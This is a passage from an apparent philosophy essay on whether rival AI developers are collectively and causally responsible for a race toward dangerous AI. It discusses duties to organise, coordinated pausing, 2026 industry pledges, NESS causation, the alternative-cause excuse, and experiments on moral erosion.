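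Blomberg and Hindriks still think that the robbers who agreed are usually more to blame. In their view, blame depends on the quality of a person's will, and someone who joins in a shared wrong also commits themselves to the success of the other person's wrongdoing. The difference does not come from dividing up a fixed amount of blame, because if we replaced one robber with a machine that did the same things, the other would be just as blameworthy as before. Nor is it explained simply by the fact that people who have agreed on a plan are more likely to carry it through. Blomberg and Hindriks admit that when they described the two robberies to people, some saw no difference in blame.

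An AI race is even further from a shared intention than the strangers' robbery. Each stranger hopes the other will go ahead, because that makes their own crime easier, but a developer in a race would prefer its rivals to hold back, as the payoff table in the first section showed. Developers also plan to take one another's customers and staff, so their plans do not fit together as Bratman requires. Blomberg and Hindriks's argument implies that developers who merely react to one another are less to blame, other things being equal, than if they had agreed to cut their testing.

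A second difference, which also favours the developers, is that the robbers intend to steal, whereas nobody in the race need intend a disaster. The developers' fault, if any, would be recklessness or negligence. But the reason for holding the strangers responsible may also apply to the developers. If a developer knows that its rivals will respond to an early release by shortening their own tests, it has some control over how fast they go, and it cannot avoid responsibility for that merely because it had no agreement with them.

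This way of holding developers responsible leaves no responsibility gap, because Blomberg and Hindriks call people collectively responsible only when each of them is responsible for the same outcome. If the race resembles the strangers' robbery, every developer that knowingly took part is responsible, whether or not the industry is an agent.

Strategic interaction can also improve safety. Amodei describes a "race to the top", in which Anthropic tries to get rivals to copy its safety practices. When recruits say they joined because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and reports that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This requires no agreement between companies. But it works best for practices that help a company attract staff or customers, and developing AI more slowly than a rival may not help with either.

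### Held's argument

In 1970, the philosopher Virginia Held argued that a random collection of people can sometimes be morally responsible for failing to form an organised group. Björnsson (2019), in *Collective responsibility and collective obligations without collective moral agents*, develops a case modelled on Held's. Fifteen children are playing on air mattresses near a beach when the wind changes and starts to carry them out to sea. Three of them have a parent on the beach, and there are no other adults. Each parent could swim out and save one child. But any two of them could save all fifteen by dragging a lifeboat to the water and rowing out. All three quickly realise this.

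It seems clear that the three adults ought to save all the children, although none of them could do it alone. We can set out the reasoning in steps:

1. A serious harm is coming, and the members of a collection could prevent it together but not separately.
2. They know this, or reasonably could.
3. They could organise in time, at a cost that is reasonable given the harm.
4. People in this position ought to organise.
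5. They do not organise, and they have no good excuse.
6. So they are together responsible for failing to organise.

We can hold them responsible for the harm as well only if they would probably have prevented it by organising. The adults on the beach would almost certainly have succeeded. Companies that formed a group to manage the pace of AI might choose bad rules or fail to enforce them, so we can be less sure that they would have prevented the harm.

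The developers have most room to object to steps 1 and 3. Slowing down might not prevent the harm if Chinese companies carried on. Amodei, quoted in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as US companies' lead over authoritarian countries, because otherwise projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead. This limits how much the American developers could achieve by organising, but it does not show that they could achieve nothing, since on Amodei's own account they have a lead that lets them slow down somewhat. How difficult it would be to organise also depends on the law, which restricts the agreements competitors can make.

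Step 2 is easier to establish. In the July 2026 statement, employees and leaders of these companies acknowledged both the danger and the competitive pressure. There are also only a few developers, and they know who the others are.

Another of Björnsson's cases is more favorable to the developers. Suppose that the lifeboat would hold, but it looks leaky and the adults are unsure whether it will float. If they try it and it sinks, each may lose the chance to save their own child. Björnsson thinks that the adults would have no obligation to save all the children, because nobody could demand that a parent take that risk. Similarly, a developer might reasonably doubt that its rivals would keep to a deal, and fear that it would lose its lead for nothing.

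But the developers' situation differs in two ways. A parent's duty to a drowning child is a weightier reason to hold back than a company's interest in its market share. The adults also have no time to check the boat, whereas developers may have months or years to find ways to verify what their rivals are doing. Uncertainty about a deal may excuse a company from relying on it today, but it also gives the company a reason to start working on verification.

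### Whether a group that does not exist can have a duty

Step 4 faces an objection. Many philosophers accept that only moral agents have obligations, and the three adults are not a group agent, since they have no shared beliefs and no way of making decisions as a group. If the trio cannot have a duty to save the children, it cannot have failed in that duty. The same objection applies to an industry that fails List's test.

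One reply, which Björnsson attributes to Bill Wringe, is that it is enough for a group to have the capacity to become something like an agent. The adults could organise in a few seconds if they wanted to. Björnsson doubts this, because we do not normally say that someone has a duty to respond to facts they are blamelessly unaware of. Each adult knows about the lifeboat, but it is unclear how the trio can know anything until its members have organised.

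A more promising reply is that the group's duty consists of duties of its members. These cannot simply be duties to help save all the children, since Björnsson shows that a person may have no such duty when the group does. Suppose that all three adults are secretly racist and would refuse to help the twelve children who are not theirs. Each can then truthfully say that helping to save all the children was impossible, because the other two would not have joined in. Yet it seems absurd that the three together have done nothing wrong, when any two could easily have launched the boat.

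The philosopher Stephanie Collins therefore proposes that each person has a duty to take steps towards forming a group that can act. In the beach case, this might mean calling to the others and running to the boat. Once the group exists as an agent, it has its own duty to save the children. Björnsson also mentions a proposal that people should work out what would be best for them all to do and then do their own part. Both proposals meet the objection because they put the first duty on people who can already act.

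Collins and Björnsson disagree about how closely the individual duties must be tied to the result. Collins thinks it is enough that the group would be sufficiently likely to succeed if everyone did their duty. Björnsson thinks the group may then have only an obligation to try, and that an obligation to succeed requires that the group would succeed if everyone did their duty. For AI developers, an obligation to try seems more plausible, because even sincere efforts to agree on limits could fail.

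The objection is also weaker against companies than against strangers on a beach. If List is right, each developer is already an agent, so the company as well as its leaders can have a duty to take steps towards organising. The industry does not need to be an agent for its members to have this duty.

In *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization*, Kahn (2023) considers harms that result from many uncoordinated actions and are worse than the sum of the wrongs traceable to individuals. Kahn argues that the contributors must work towards effective bodies that reliably and fairly prevent the harm, whereas Collins places the duty on those who could help by organising, whether or not they contribute to the problem. In AI, Collins's duty could therefore apply to governments or chip makers, while Kahn's falls most directly on the developers.

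Kahn adds a duty of restraint: when serious harm is close and organising would take too long, people must avoid the kind of action that contributes to the harm, if restraint could help prevent it. A developer pressing for a treaty would therefore not be free to race as hard as it could in the meantime, if holding back might help. Kahn's analysis does not apply where each contribution is already wrong by itself. If releasing a poorly tested model is reckless whatever rivals do, the company should not release it, and no argument about groups is needed to show this.

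Kahn credits Collins with the point that giving people these duties also closes the gap in blame, if people are to blame for a bad outcome when they neglect duties that would have prevented it. However, the case of the racist adults shows that this may not always work. Each could say that calling out to the others would have achieved nothing. We could then blame each adult for their attitude and for not trying, but only the three together would be to blame for twelve children not being saved. This would be a responsibility gap in van de Poel's sense.

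Björnsson also varies the case. If one adult is willing to help and the other two refuse, the willing adult is not to blame, but each of the others ought to have helped, because each could have made the difference. If all three are willing, none can use the others' refusal as an excuse. To apply this to AI companies, we need to know which developers were prepared to slow down and whether the others knew it.

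### The Frontier Model Forum and coordinated pausing

The developers have had a channel for working together since 2023, when Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. In the same year, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a scheme for slowing down together. It has five steps:

1. Developers, or outside bodies, test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help design biological weapons.
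2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and similar models, and stops publishing related research.
3. The other developers receive a warning and do the same with their own similar models.
4. Researchers investigate the danger and the developers put precautions in place.
5. Work resumes only when the models meet certain safety thresholds.

The pausing scheme has four versions. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, or agree with each other to pause. They could also hire the same auditor and agree to stop if any of their models failed, or the law could require them to pause. In the voluntary version, nothing stops a company from ignoring a warning. Alaga and Schuett suggest protecting whistleblowers and giving an outside body the right to read documents and interview staff. They leave open how dangerous a model would have to be to trigger a pause,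 and which other models would count as similar.

Alaga and Schuett identify antitrust law as a major obstacle. It restricts agreements between competitors because companies that agree to hold back their products can leave customers with less choice and higher prices. A pact to delay new AI models could look like such an agreement even if its purpose was safety. The legal risk depends on how the scheme is designed. Alaga and Schuett think developers could avoid some of the legal concerns by having an outside body, such as a shared auditor or the Frontier Model Forum, pass on the warnings. If a law required every developer to pause, they would not need an agreement with one another. Developers may therefore have good reason not to sign a private pact, but antitrust law does little to excuse them from seeking a lawful alternative.

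It is harder to say whether the developers already had a duty to organise in 2023. Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts, of whom 93% thought that AI laboratories should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. This is evidence that people in the field recognised the danger, although the question was not about pausing together. But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thinks that slowing down made little sense then, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks of later ones. Even if that is right, a duty to prepare could have begun well before a duty to slow down, because it takes time to agree on tests and ways to check compliance.

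### September 2026 and after

Within nine hours on 12 September 2026, leaders of four of the biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace of AI development. In Berkowitz's account, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* in the morning. Elon Musk, whose company xAI had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI then agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and in the evening Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed more work.

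Amodei's plan has three parts. Each company would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, to let them check whether it kept its commitments. Companies in democratic countries would then coordinate on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for anyone else, and Altman said OpenAI would follow.

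Anthropic and OpenAI have described the legal obstacles differently. Amodei writes that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. Both could be right, because a company can let evaluators into its own offices without its rivals' agreement but cannot limit how fast those rivals work. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down voluntarily and said their statements would otherwise look like a bid to shape regulation in their own favour.

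After 12 September, the statements made it much harder for a company to say that proposing a joint slowdown would have been pointless. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thinks the companies still saw a prisoner's dilemma. But if all four leaders meant what they wrote, their companies were more like willing adults who were unsure whether the others would row than like the three racist adults, each of whom would have refused.

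Three of the companies had already begun to work together. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that they were in talks before Amodei's essay appeared, and OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on such a body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Stan (2026) describes the plan in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The companies modelled the body on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The new body would set standards for testing models before release and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies first wanted federal oversight, but decided to go ahead without it after a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration.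 They hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, but had not said what enforcement powers it would have.

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact that calls for four layers of controls and audits, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. President Trump called it "morally binding", but *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) notes that nobody announced any means of enforcing it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the developers were "moving together as one".

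Huang's description goes too far. Under the accord, each company mostly promises to supervise itself, which it can do without a shared plan. Basu sums up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and self-police. On the same day, OpenAI unveiled products meant to make its AI more capable and independent. The accord may make development safer, but it did not commit the companies to slowing down.

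In November, Amodei reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and proposed principles for legislation, including "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement and measures to pace the frontier more generally. The proposal suggests that the companies had not already agreed on such limits. Altman had told the UN Security Council in September that OpenAI would slow down, but that promise covered only his own company. At the start of December, the standards body was still a plan, and the developers had no public agreement on how fast to go.

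### Whether the developers are still unorganised

Whether rival developers form a group depends on what we are asking them to do. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic share the aim of setting up a standards body and presumably have compatible plans for it. They are acting jointly on that project, which makes them a collective of van de Poel's second type. If the body opens with its own staff, rules and power to make decisions, it could become a group agent in List's sense. Meta and xAI have signed the accord, but Stan does not name them as founders of the standards body. The Chinese developers are not part of the accord or the body.

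On the pace of development, the companies remain an occasional collection at most, because they have no common limit and no procedure for setting one. However, they have had an industry body since 2023, their leaders have met at the White House, and several of them have said publicly that the pace is too fast. Held's argument applies more strongly to them than to people who meet by chance on a beach, because they have had far more time to organise and better means of doing so.

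This makes a gap less likely but does not rule one out. If a company had a duty to seek a common limit and made no serious attempt, we can blame it for the failure. If several companies tried and the government refused the legal support they needed, some of the responsibility moves to the officials who refused. The hardest case would be one where every company tried in good faith and they still could not agree, perhaps because they could not verify one another's promises. If the companies founded a standards body and gave it power over testing but deliberately kept the pace of training outside its remit, they could no longer say they had lacked a way to decide that pace together.

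## Causation and the claim that someone else would have built it

A company could admit that it should have sought a common limit on the pace of AI and still deny that it caused the disaster that followed. Its rivals were building much the same systems, so its lawyers could argue that the disaster would have happened without the company. This defence relies on the causality condition, which Braham and van Hees treat as necessary for moral responsibility. But if the defence works for one company, it seems to work for its rivals too, which would mean that none of them caused the disaster.

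### The but-for test

Lawyers and philosophers usually start with the but-for test, under which an act caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without the act. To apply it, we imagine the same world without the act and ask whether the outcome still occurs.

The but-for test counts too many things as causes. A murderer's grandmother passes it, since the murder would not have happened if she had never had children. Stewart (2012), in *Overdetermined Atrocities*, also imagines someone who shoots at a former lover and only grazes her leg, after which lightning kills her on the way to hospital. She would not have died but for the shot, yet it would be odd to call this murder. Many legal systems therefore add a second requirement, which English-speaking lawyers often call proximate cause, to exclude causes that are too remote or too freakish.

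Stewart, a legal scholar who studies international crimes, is more interested in what the but-for test leaves out. Suppose eight soldiers shoot a prisoner at the same moment, and each bullet alone would have been fatal. If we take away any one soldier, the prisoner still dies, so no soldier is a but-for cause of the death. The death is overdetermined, meaning it had more than one sufficient cause. Stewart finds the same structure in the 1945 bombing of Dresden, where about 8,000 airmen took part and no single airman made much difference to the firestorm.

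The but-for test can give strange results when a group votes. Suppose a company's board of fifteen approves a crime by eight votes to seven. Each of the eight directors is a but-for cause of the decision, because the motion would have failed without their vote. Under this test, one of them could escape causal responsibility by persuading a ninth director to vote for the crime, since the motion would then pass without any one of the nine and none of them would be a but-for cause.

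### The NESS test

Many legal theorists now prefer the NESS test, whose name stands for "necessary element of a sufficient set". H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré introduced the idea, and Richard Wright developed it. On Wright's definition, a condition caused an outcome if and only if it was a necessary element of a set of actual earlier conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. For the first soldier in the firing squad, the test works like this:

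1. List the conditions that actually held. An unprotected prisoner stood within range, and eight soldiers fired accurately.
2. Choose a set of these conditions that was enough to kill the prisoner. The first soldier's shot, together with the prisoner's position and lack of protection, is such a set.
3. Remove the first soldier's shot from the set. An unprotected prisoner standing within range remains, and that is not enough for a death.
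4. Conclude that the shot was necessary for the set to be sufficient, and was therefore a cause.

The same steps show that each of the other seven shots was a cause. A larger set containing all eight shots would still be sufficient without the first soldier's shot, but that shot is still a cause because one suitable set is enough. Braham and van Hees (2009) point out in *Degrees of Causation* that the but-for test remains part of the NESS test. We apply it to a chosen set of conditions instead of to everything that happened.

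Thompson similarly repairs the but-for test by counting an act as a cause if it would have been necessary without any other sufficient act. This works for the firing squad but, read literally, fails when the other acts were sufficient only in combination. The NESS test covers both cases.

Stewart worries mainly that the NESS test may count too many people as causes. Shortly before Christmas 2001, demand for new electronics raised the price of coltan, a mineral used in phones and games consoles, by 1,000% in the part of the Democratic Republic of Congo where a militia leader, Thomas Lubanga, was fighting. Atrocities increased as armed groups fought over the mining sites. If ordinary shoppers' demand was part of a sufficient set, they may have been among the causes of the atrocities. By the same reasoning, the causes of an AI disaster might include investors, chip makers and everyone who paid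 for a chatbot. This is a smaller problem than it looks, because causation is only one of the conditions for blame. A subscriber could be a very small cause of the AI race without having done anything wrong.

### The excuse from alternative cause

Thompson's name for the defence "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" is the excuse from alternative cause. Officials use it more than private individuals do because organisations can often replace people, so the claim is more likely to be true. Thompson's argument against the excuse does not dispute the facts:

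1. Suppose the excuse is valid for one contributor, because someone else would have done the same thing.
2. It then implies that this other person would have been responsible instead.
3. But the other person could also point to a replacement, who could do the same.
4. So the excuse clears each of them in turn, and no one is responsible.

Someone who believes in responsibility gaps might accept this conclusion, since the claim that nobody is responsible is not a contradiction. But the excuse is supposed to show that the contributor was not a cause, and that is much harder to defend. The bullets killed the prisoner, so at least one of the shots must have contributed to the death. Each soldier's excuse relies on the other shots being lethal, but his own shot was just like them. Thompson's argument therefore gives good reason to think that replaceable people can be causes. To be blameworthy,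 they must also have had a reasonable alternative.

The other soldiers in the firing squad actually fired, but when a company claims that someone else would have built a system, it often means that a rival would have done so later. Suppose company A releases a dangerous model in March that causes a disaster in April, and company B would have released a similar model in June. Philosophers call this pre-emption. Under the NESS test, A's release is a cause of the disaster and B's plans are not, because Wright allows only actual conditions into the set, and B had not released anything.

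Stewart's example of pre-emption is Viktor Bout, an arms dealer who sold weapons to both sides in Angola's civil war and later said, "If I didn't do it, someone else would." Stewart suggests that to decide what Bout caused, we should imagine a world that differs as little as possible from the real one, taking away Bout's sales without adding sales that other dealers might have made. This does not fully satisfy Stewart, who still asks why it should matter morally that the weapons came through Bout if another dealer was certain to step in.

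One answer is that the excuse confuses what Bout caused with how many lives he could have saved by refusing to sell. The number he could have saved depends on what other dealers would have done, and it may matter a great deal when someone is deciding whether to stop. But what he caused depends on what actually happened, and what other dealers would have done doesn't change the history of the weapons that reached Angola.

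There may also have been no substitute ready. Stewart contrasts Bout with the companies that did business with South Africa's apartheid government. Many other companies could easily have taken their place, whereas few dealers could run guns into Angola. Frontier developers are more like Bout, since few companies have the chips, money and staff to train the most capable models. Even if a rival was close behind, it might have built a different system or found the fault before release. A company that relies on this excuse should have to show that its rival would have done the same dangerous thing.

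### Describing the outcome more narrowly

Thompson also recommends being more specific about outcomes. If we ask who caused the environmental harm from the Gulf oil spill, we may not find any individual without whom it would not have happened. We are more likely to find one if we ask who caused the failure to take the usual safety precautions in drilling the well. An inquiry into an AI disaster could likewise ask who cancelled a particular test, or who approved a release before the results arrived. The claim that a rival would have built the system anyway is then a much weaker causal excuse, because no rival would have cancelled this company's test.

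Courts also describe outcomes narrowly, but for a different purpose. They may accept that the prisoner would have died anyway and ask whether she would have died exactly as she did without a given soldier's shot. Stewart objects that this makes almost anything a cause. If one person paints a vase blue and another smashes it, the painter becomes a cause of the destruction, because without the paint the fragments would not have been blue. The manufacturer of the prisoner's T-shirt likewise becomes a cause of her death, because the bullets went through it. We ignore the paint and the T-shirt only because we already believe they are irrelevant, but the test was supposed to determine whether they are.

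Thompson's advice can survive this objection if we choose a description because it picks out something important. For example, a cancelled safety test matters whoever cancelled it, but the colour of a broken vase has nothing to do with why it broke. Timing can matter too. If A's release brings a disaster forward by a year, and governments would have used that year to prepare, A has caused a loss even if B would later have caused a similar disaster.

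However, narrow descriptions also limit what each person is responsible for. A manager who is responsible for cancelling a test is not automatically responsible for everything that followed. Nobody may be to blame for much of the harm, even if several people are to blame for particular decisions.

### Three companies that all continue

Suppose that companies A, B and C all continue a dangerous line of research, and a disaster follows. The table shows the result of each test for different numbers of companies needed to cause the disaster.

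| Companies needed for the disaster | But-for causes | NESS causes | Who would have had to stop to prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | None | A, B and C | All three |
| Any two | None | A, B and C | Any two |
| All three | A, B and C | A, B and C | Any one |

If any one company's research is enough to cause the disaster, the case is like the firing squad. The disaster would have happened without A, but A's research was sufficient by itself, so it passes the NESS test, as does the research of B and C.

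If two companies are needed, no single company's research is necessary or sufficient. Braham and van Hees give an example with the same structure. Three people walking in the woods find a jogger trapped under a fallen tree. Any two of them could lift it, but all three do. The but-for test implies that none of the walkers caused the rescue, which is absurd. Under the NESS test, each of them did, because each belongs to two pairs that could have lifted the tree. Similarly, A's research counts as a cause because it is a necessary part of the pair A and B, and of the pair A and C.

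If the disaster requires all three companies, every company is a cause under both tests, and the excuse from alternative cause is false because B and C could not have produced the disaster without A. A company that calls itself replaceable must therefore believe that its rivals could cause the harm by themselves, and it may have to defend that belief with evidence.

The NESS test only tells us whether something was a cause. Braham and van Hees argue that causal contributions also come in degrees, which we can measure by counting the sufficient sets in which a person's act was necessary. Suppose the disaster requires three units of risky research, and A does two units while B and C do one each. There are three sufficient sets:

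- A and B, in which both are necessary.
- A and C, in which both are necessary.
- A, B and C, in which only A is necessary.

A is necessary three times, and B and C once each. Dividing by the total of five gives A three-fifths of the causation, although it did only half of the research, and gives B and C one-fifth each. These shares are a version of the Penrose–Banzhaf index, which measures each voter's power.

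These shares don't measure blame, since B might have done less research than A but known much more about the danger. They also don't determine who should compensate the victims, because the law can sometimes make one contributor liable for the whole loss.

### What people do together

Under the NESS test, A is a cause of a disaster that it could not have prevented alone in the first two rows of the table. If stopping would have achieved nothing, it is not obvious why A was wrong to continue.

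Derek Parfit gave an influential answer in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment and either shot would have killed him. Neither shooter makes him worse off, since the other shot would have killed him anyway, but together they do. Parfit concludes that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, even if the act itself harms nobody. On this view, each of the three companies may have acted wrongly because of what they did together.

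Parfit also limited the group to the smallest set of people who, by all acting differently, would have spared the victims harm. If companies A, B and C were each enough to cause the disaster, the group consists of those three. A fourth company that stayed out of dangerous research does not belong to it, because the disaster would have been avoided if only the other three had acted differently.

Parfit applied the same reasoning to effects too small to notice. In the case of the harmless torturers, each torturer flips a switch that makes no perceptible difference to a victim's pain, but the victim ends up in agony because so many of them do it. Gunnemyr (2021), in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*, also thinks each torturer has a reason to refrain, but explains it through causation. Flipping one switch is among the causes of the pain and brings it closer to happening, meaning that fewer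 further changes would be needed to produce it. Gunnemyr argues that this is a reason not to flip the switch even if the pain would have occurred anyway, provided it might not have. A company could therefore have a reason to stop even if its rivals will probably continue, as long as they might not.

But people deciding what to do should consider more than what they would achieve together. In another of Parfit's examples, a hundred miners are trapped, and four people can save them by standing on a platform. One of the four could instead go elsewhere and single-handedly save ten other people, and a fifth person is ready to take the empty place on the platform. That rescuer should go and save the ten, because with a replacement available, the hundred miners will survive either way.

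The same consideration can favour taking part in something terrible. Stewart discusses an argument by the philosopher Jonathan Glover about the side effects of refusing. An airman who dropped his bombs on empty fields outside Dresden might have faced a court martial and lost his family's income without saving anyone. If only consequences matter, these harms would count in favour of bombing the city. A developer could similarly argue that if it stopped, its staff would lose their jobs and it would lose any influence over safety standards, while nobody would be safer. Parfit's view explains why continuing might still be wrong, but it doesn't show that stopping would do any good.

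### How much difference stopping makes

In the examples so far, we knew how many companies it takes to cause a disaster and that the others would continue. In practice, a company that stops may lower the risk without removing it, and its rivals may change what they do. Some invented numbers help separate these effects.

Suppose each of three companies has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the risks are independent. The chance that none of them causes one is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 85.7%, so the chance that at least one does is about 14.3%. The table shows what could happen if company A stops.

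| What the companies do | Risk from each company that continues | Joint risk |
|---|---|---|
| All three continue | 5% | 14.3% |
| A stops, and B and C carry on as before | 5% | 9.75% |
| A stops, and B and C take more risk | 7% | 13.5% |
| A stops, and B and C take less risk | 4% | 7.8% |

If B and C do not react, A reduces the joint risk by about 4.5 percentage points. If they rise to 7% each, perhaps because they hire A's researchers and use revenue from A's customers to expand faster, the reduction is only about 0.75 points. B and C have then replaced about five-sixths of the risk that A removed. Even so, if the catastrophe would kill a million people, a reduction of 0.75 points would save about 7,500 lives on average. Partial replacement is therefore a much weaker excuse than full replacement would be.

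Stopping can also raise the joint risk above what it was before A stopped, if the risks from B and C rise above about 7.4% each. A company that expects this needs a reason to think its rivals would become that much more dangerous, not just that they would keep going.

The last row of the table describes a company whose presence makes its rivals hurry. If B and C were cutting their tests mainly to keep up with A, they may restore some of those tests when A stops. If that lowers their risks to 4% each, the joint risk falls by about 6.4 points, more than A's own 5% risk. A company that sets the pace may therefore do more good by stopping than its own safety record suggests. Its leaders might overlook this if they counted only the accidents their own models could cause.

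Some people who use the excuse from alternative cause add that their replacement would be worse. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, give the example of Boris Johnson, who opposed a motion in 2016 to suspend British arms sales to Saudi Arabia, arguing that other Western countries would happily supply the weapons with fewer scruples. A cautious AI developer can make a similar case. Suppose developer A's risk is 2%, while B and C are at 5% each, for a joint risk of 11.6%. If A leaves and the others do not react, the joint risk falls to 9.75%, so A's caution is not enough to justify staying. But if B and C each rise to 7% in response, the joint risk becomes 13.5%, and A's departure has made everyone less safe. The argument therefore depends on A making its rivals more careful, or at least keeping them from becoming more reckless.

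The assumption that the risks are independent also matters. If all three companies use the same flawed method, their models may all fail in the same circumstances. In the extreme case, where either all three cause a catastrophe or none does, the joint risk is only 5%, but A cannot reduce it by stopping alone, because any catastrophe would again be overdetermined. A company's claim that it makes no difference is therefore more plausible when the companies share a weakness than when each has its own.

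Raising the risk of a disaster is not the same as causing one. Braham and van Hees borrow an example from the philosopher David Lewis, in which two aeroplanes each carry an unreliable bomb and only one bomb goes off. Both bombs made the headline "Airline Bomb Disaster" more likely, but only the one that exploded caused it. If B's model causes a catastrophe, A is not a cause just because it ran a similar risk. A might be a cause if its early release led B to skip the test that would have found the fault. Otherwise, we could blame A for recklessness but not for the catastrophe.

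### Whether being replaceable makes people act worse

Even if the excuse from alternative cause is a bad one, people who believe it may behave worse. Falk and colleagues tested a related idea in Bonn with 252 people, mainly students. In one condition, 124 participants each decided alone whether to save a mouse and receive nothing, or have it killed and receive €10. They had watched a video of mice being gassed. In the other condition, 128 participants made the same choice simultaneously in groups of eight. If anyone in a group took the money, all eight of its mice died, but only those who took it were paid.

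When participants decided alone, 46.0% chose to kill mice for money. In the groups, 58.6% did, and all the mice died because every group contained at least one person who took the money. People who thought their own choice was unlikely to change the outcome were more willing to kill. But among those who were certain they could not save the mice, 17.9% refused the money. For these people, it seems, knowing that others would do it anyway was not a good enough reason to take part.

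The researchers used surplus laboratory mice that would all have been killed without the experiment, but participants learned this only afterwards, so they had to decide as if the mice's lives were at stake.

Falk and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a charity for children with cancer. Participants could take €10 or give the charity €15. In the groups of eight, the charity received €120 if everyone chose to give and nothing if anyone took the money. Among people deciding alone, 39.7% took the money, compared with 58.3% of those in groups, and no group made a donation. In a second round, the share taking the money barely changed among people deciding alone but rose by 12.5 percentage points in groups. Participants greatly overestimated their chance of being decisive, so more accurate beliefs would probably have made them more selfish.

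In another version, group members chose in turn and could see earlier choices. Overall, 72.1% took the money in the first round. About 32% took it when no one before them had, compared with about 95% when someone had. AI companies' situation is in some ways closer to this version, since they can often see when a rival has released a new model.

These experiments match the first row of the three-company table, in which one contributor is enough to cause the harm. They suggest that people become more willing to contribute when their own restraint seems pointless. However, the participants could not negotiate, and those who chose at the same time could not see one another refuse. Company leaders can negotiate and set a visible example, so they have less reason to assume that restraint is pointless.

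In a market, a replacement may step in only after someone refuses a deal. Bartling and Özdemir (2023), in *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, tested in a series of experiments whether people then use the excuse "if I don't do it, someone else will" to justify a selfish choice. An earlier version (2017) reported that people did not use the excuse when a social norm marked the selfish act as immoral. Without such a norm, they were more inclined to act selfishly if someone else could take their place. The published version describes the data only as consistent with the possibility that a clear norm limits the excuse's effect.

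Danzer and Holzmann (2025), in *Excuse My Behavior*, tested the wording of the excuse on 2,369 people in Germany. Participants chose, for example, between a flight from Munich to Paris that cost €85 and would emit 180 kg of carbon dioxide, and a train that cost €110 and would emit 24 kg. The choices were hypothetical, but for some participants the researchers carried out one choice by paying them the money saved or funding a matching cut in emissions. One group read that the flight would take place anyway and that someone else might take it if they did not. This raised the share choosing the flight by 5.5 percentage points compared with people who read no such statement.

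The same excuse raised the share choosing an ordinary T-shirt over an organic one by 5.4 points, though the evidence for this effect was weaker. It had no significant effect on a choice between apples. These preliminary results suggest that the excuse has a modest effect that varies by product. A different excuse, that an unused seat or unsold product might go to waste, had larger effects of 12.1 points for the flight, 11.5 for the T-shirt and 7.9 for the apples. People may therefore respond to being told that their restraint is futile even when nobody else would take their place.

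Market experiments are hard to interpret because they often change several things at once. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir repeated an influential 2013 experiment by Falk and Szech that seemed to show that markets erode moral values. They found the same main effect, but further tests indicated that repeated play, rather than market trading, caused it. In *Morals in multi-unit markets* (2020), Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman distinguish the replacement excuse from what they call market selection, in which the least moral trader determines how much trade takes place. Market selection could operate in an AI race even if most developers rejected the excuse, because one reckless company might do enough to endanger everyone.

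Danzer and Holzmann point out that experiments have produced different results on how well a norm protects against the excuse that someone else would have acted anyway. Bartling and Özdemir found that the excuse had only a limited effect where a norm opposed the behaviour. In the experiment by Ziegler and colleagues, moral restraint collapsed completely, although participants agreed with a norm against the behaviour. If the second result applies better to AI companies, their leaders could sincerely agree that nobody should race and still race when they expect a rival to take their place.

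## Ignorance and compulsion as excuses

A developer can admit that it helped cause a disaster and still deny that it deserves blame. Its leaders might plead that they did not know a disaster was likely, or that competition left them no choice. Thompson assesses both pleas under the volitional criterion, which allows an excuse to reduce blame without removing it.

### What a developer should have known

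Thompson accepts ignorance as an excuse only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. Executives are deliberately ignorant if they arrange not to hear bad news so that they can deny knowledge later, and negligent if they fail to find out what their job requires them to know.

An accuser need only show that an executive should have known that mistakes of a certain kind were probable, not that the executive could have foreseen the particular one. In Thompson's example, an oil executive might have had no idea that a certain drilling team would neglect a procedure, but should have known that such mistakes were probable, perhaps because crews had strong incentives to finish as fast as possible. Organisations tend to go wrong in familiar ways, and Thompson expects any competent official to anticipate this and take reasonable precautions.

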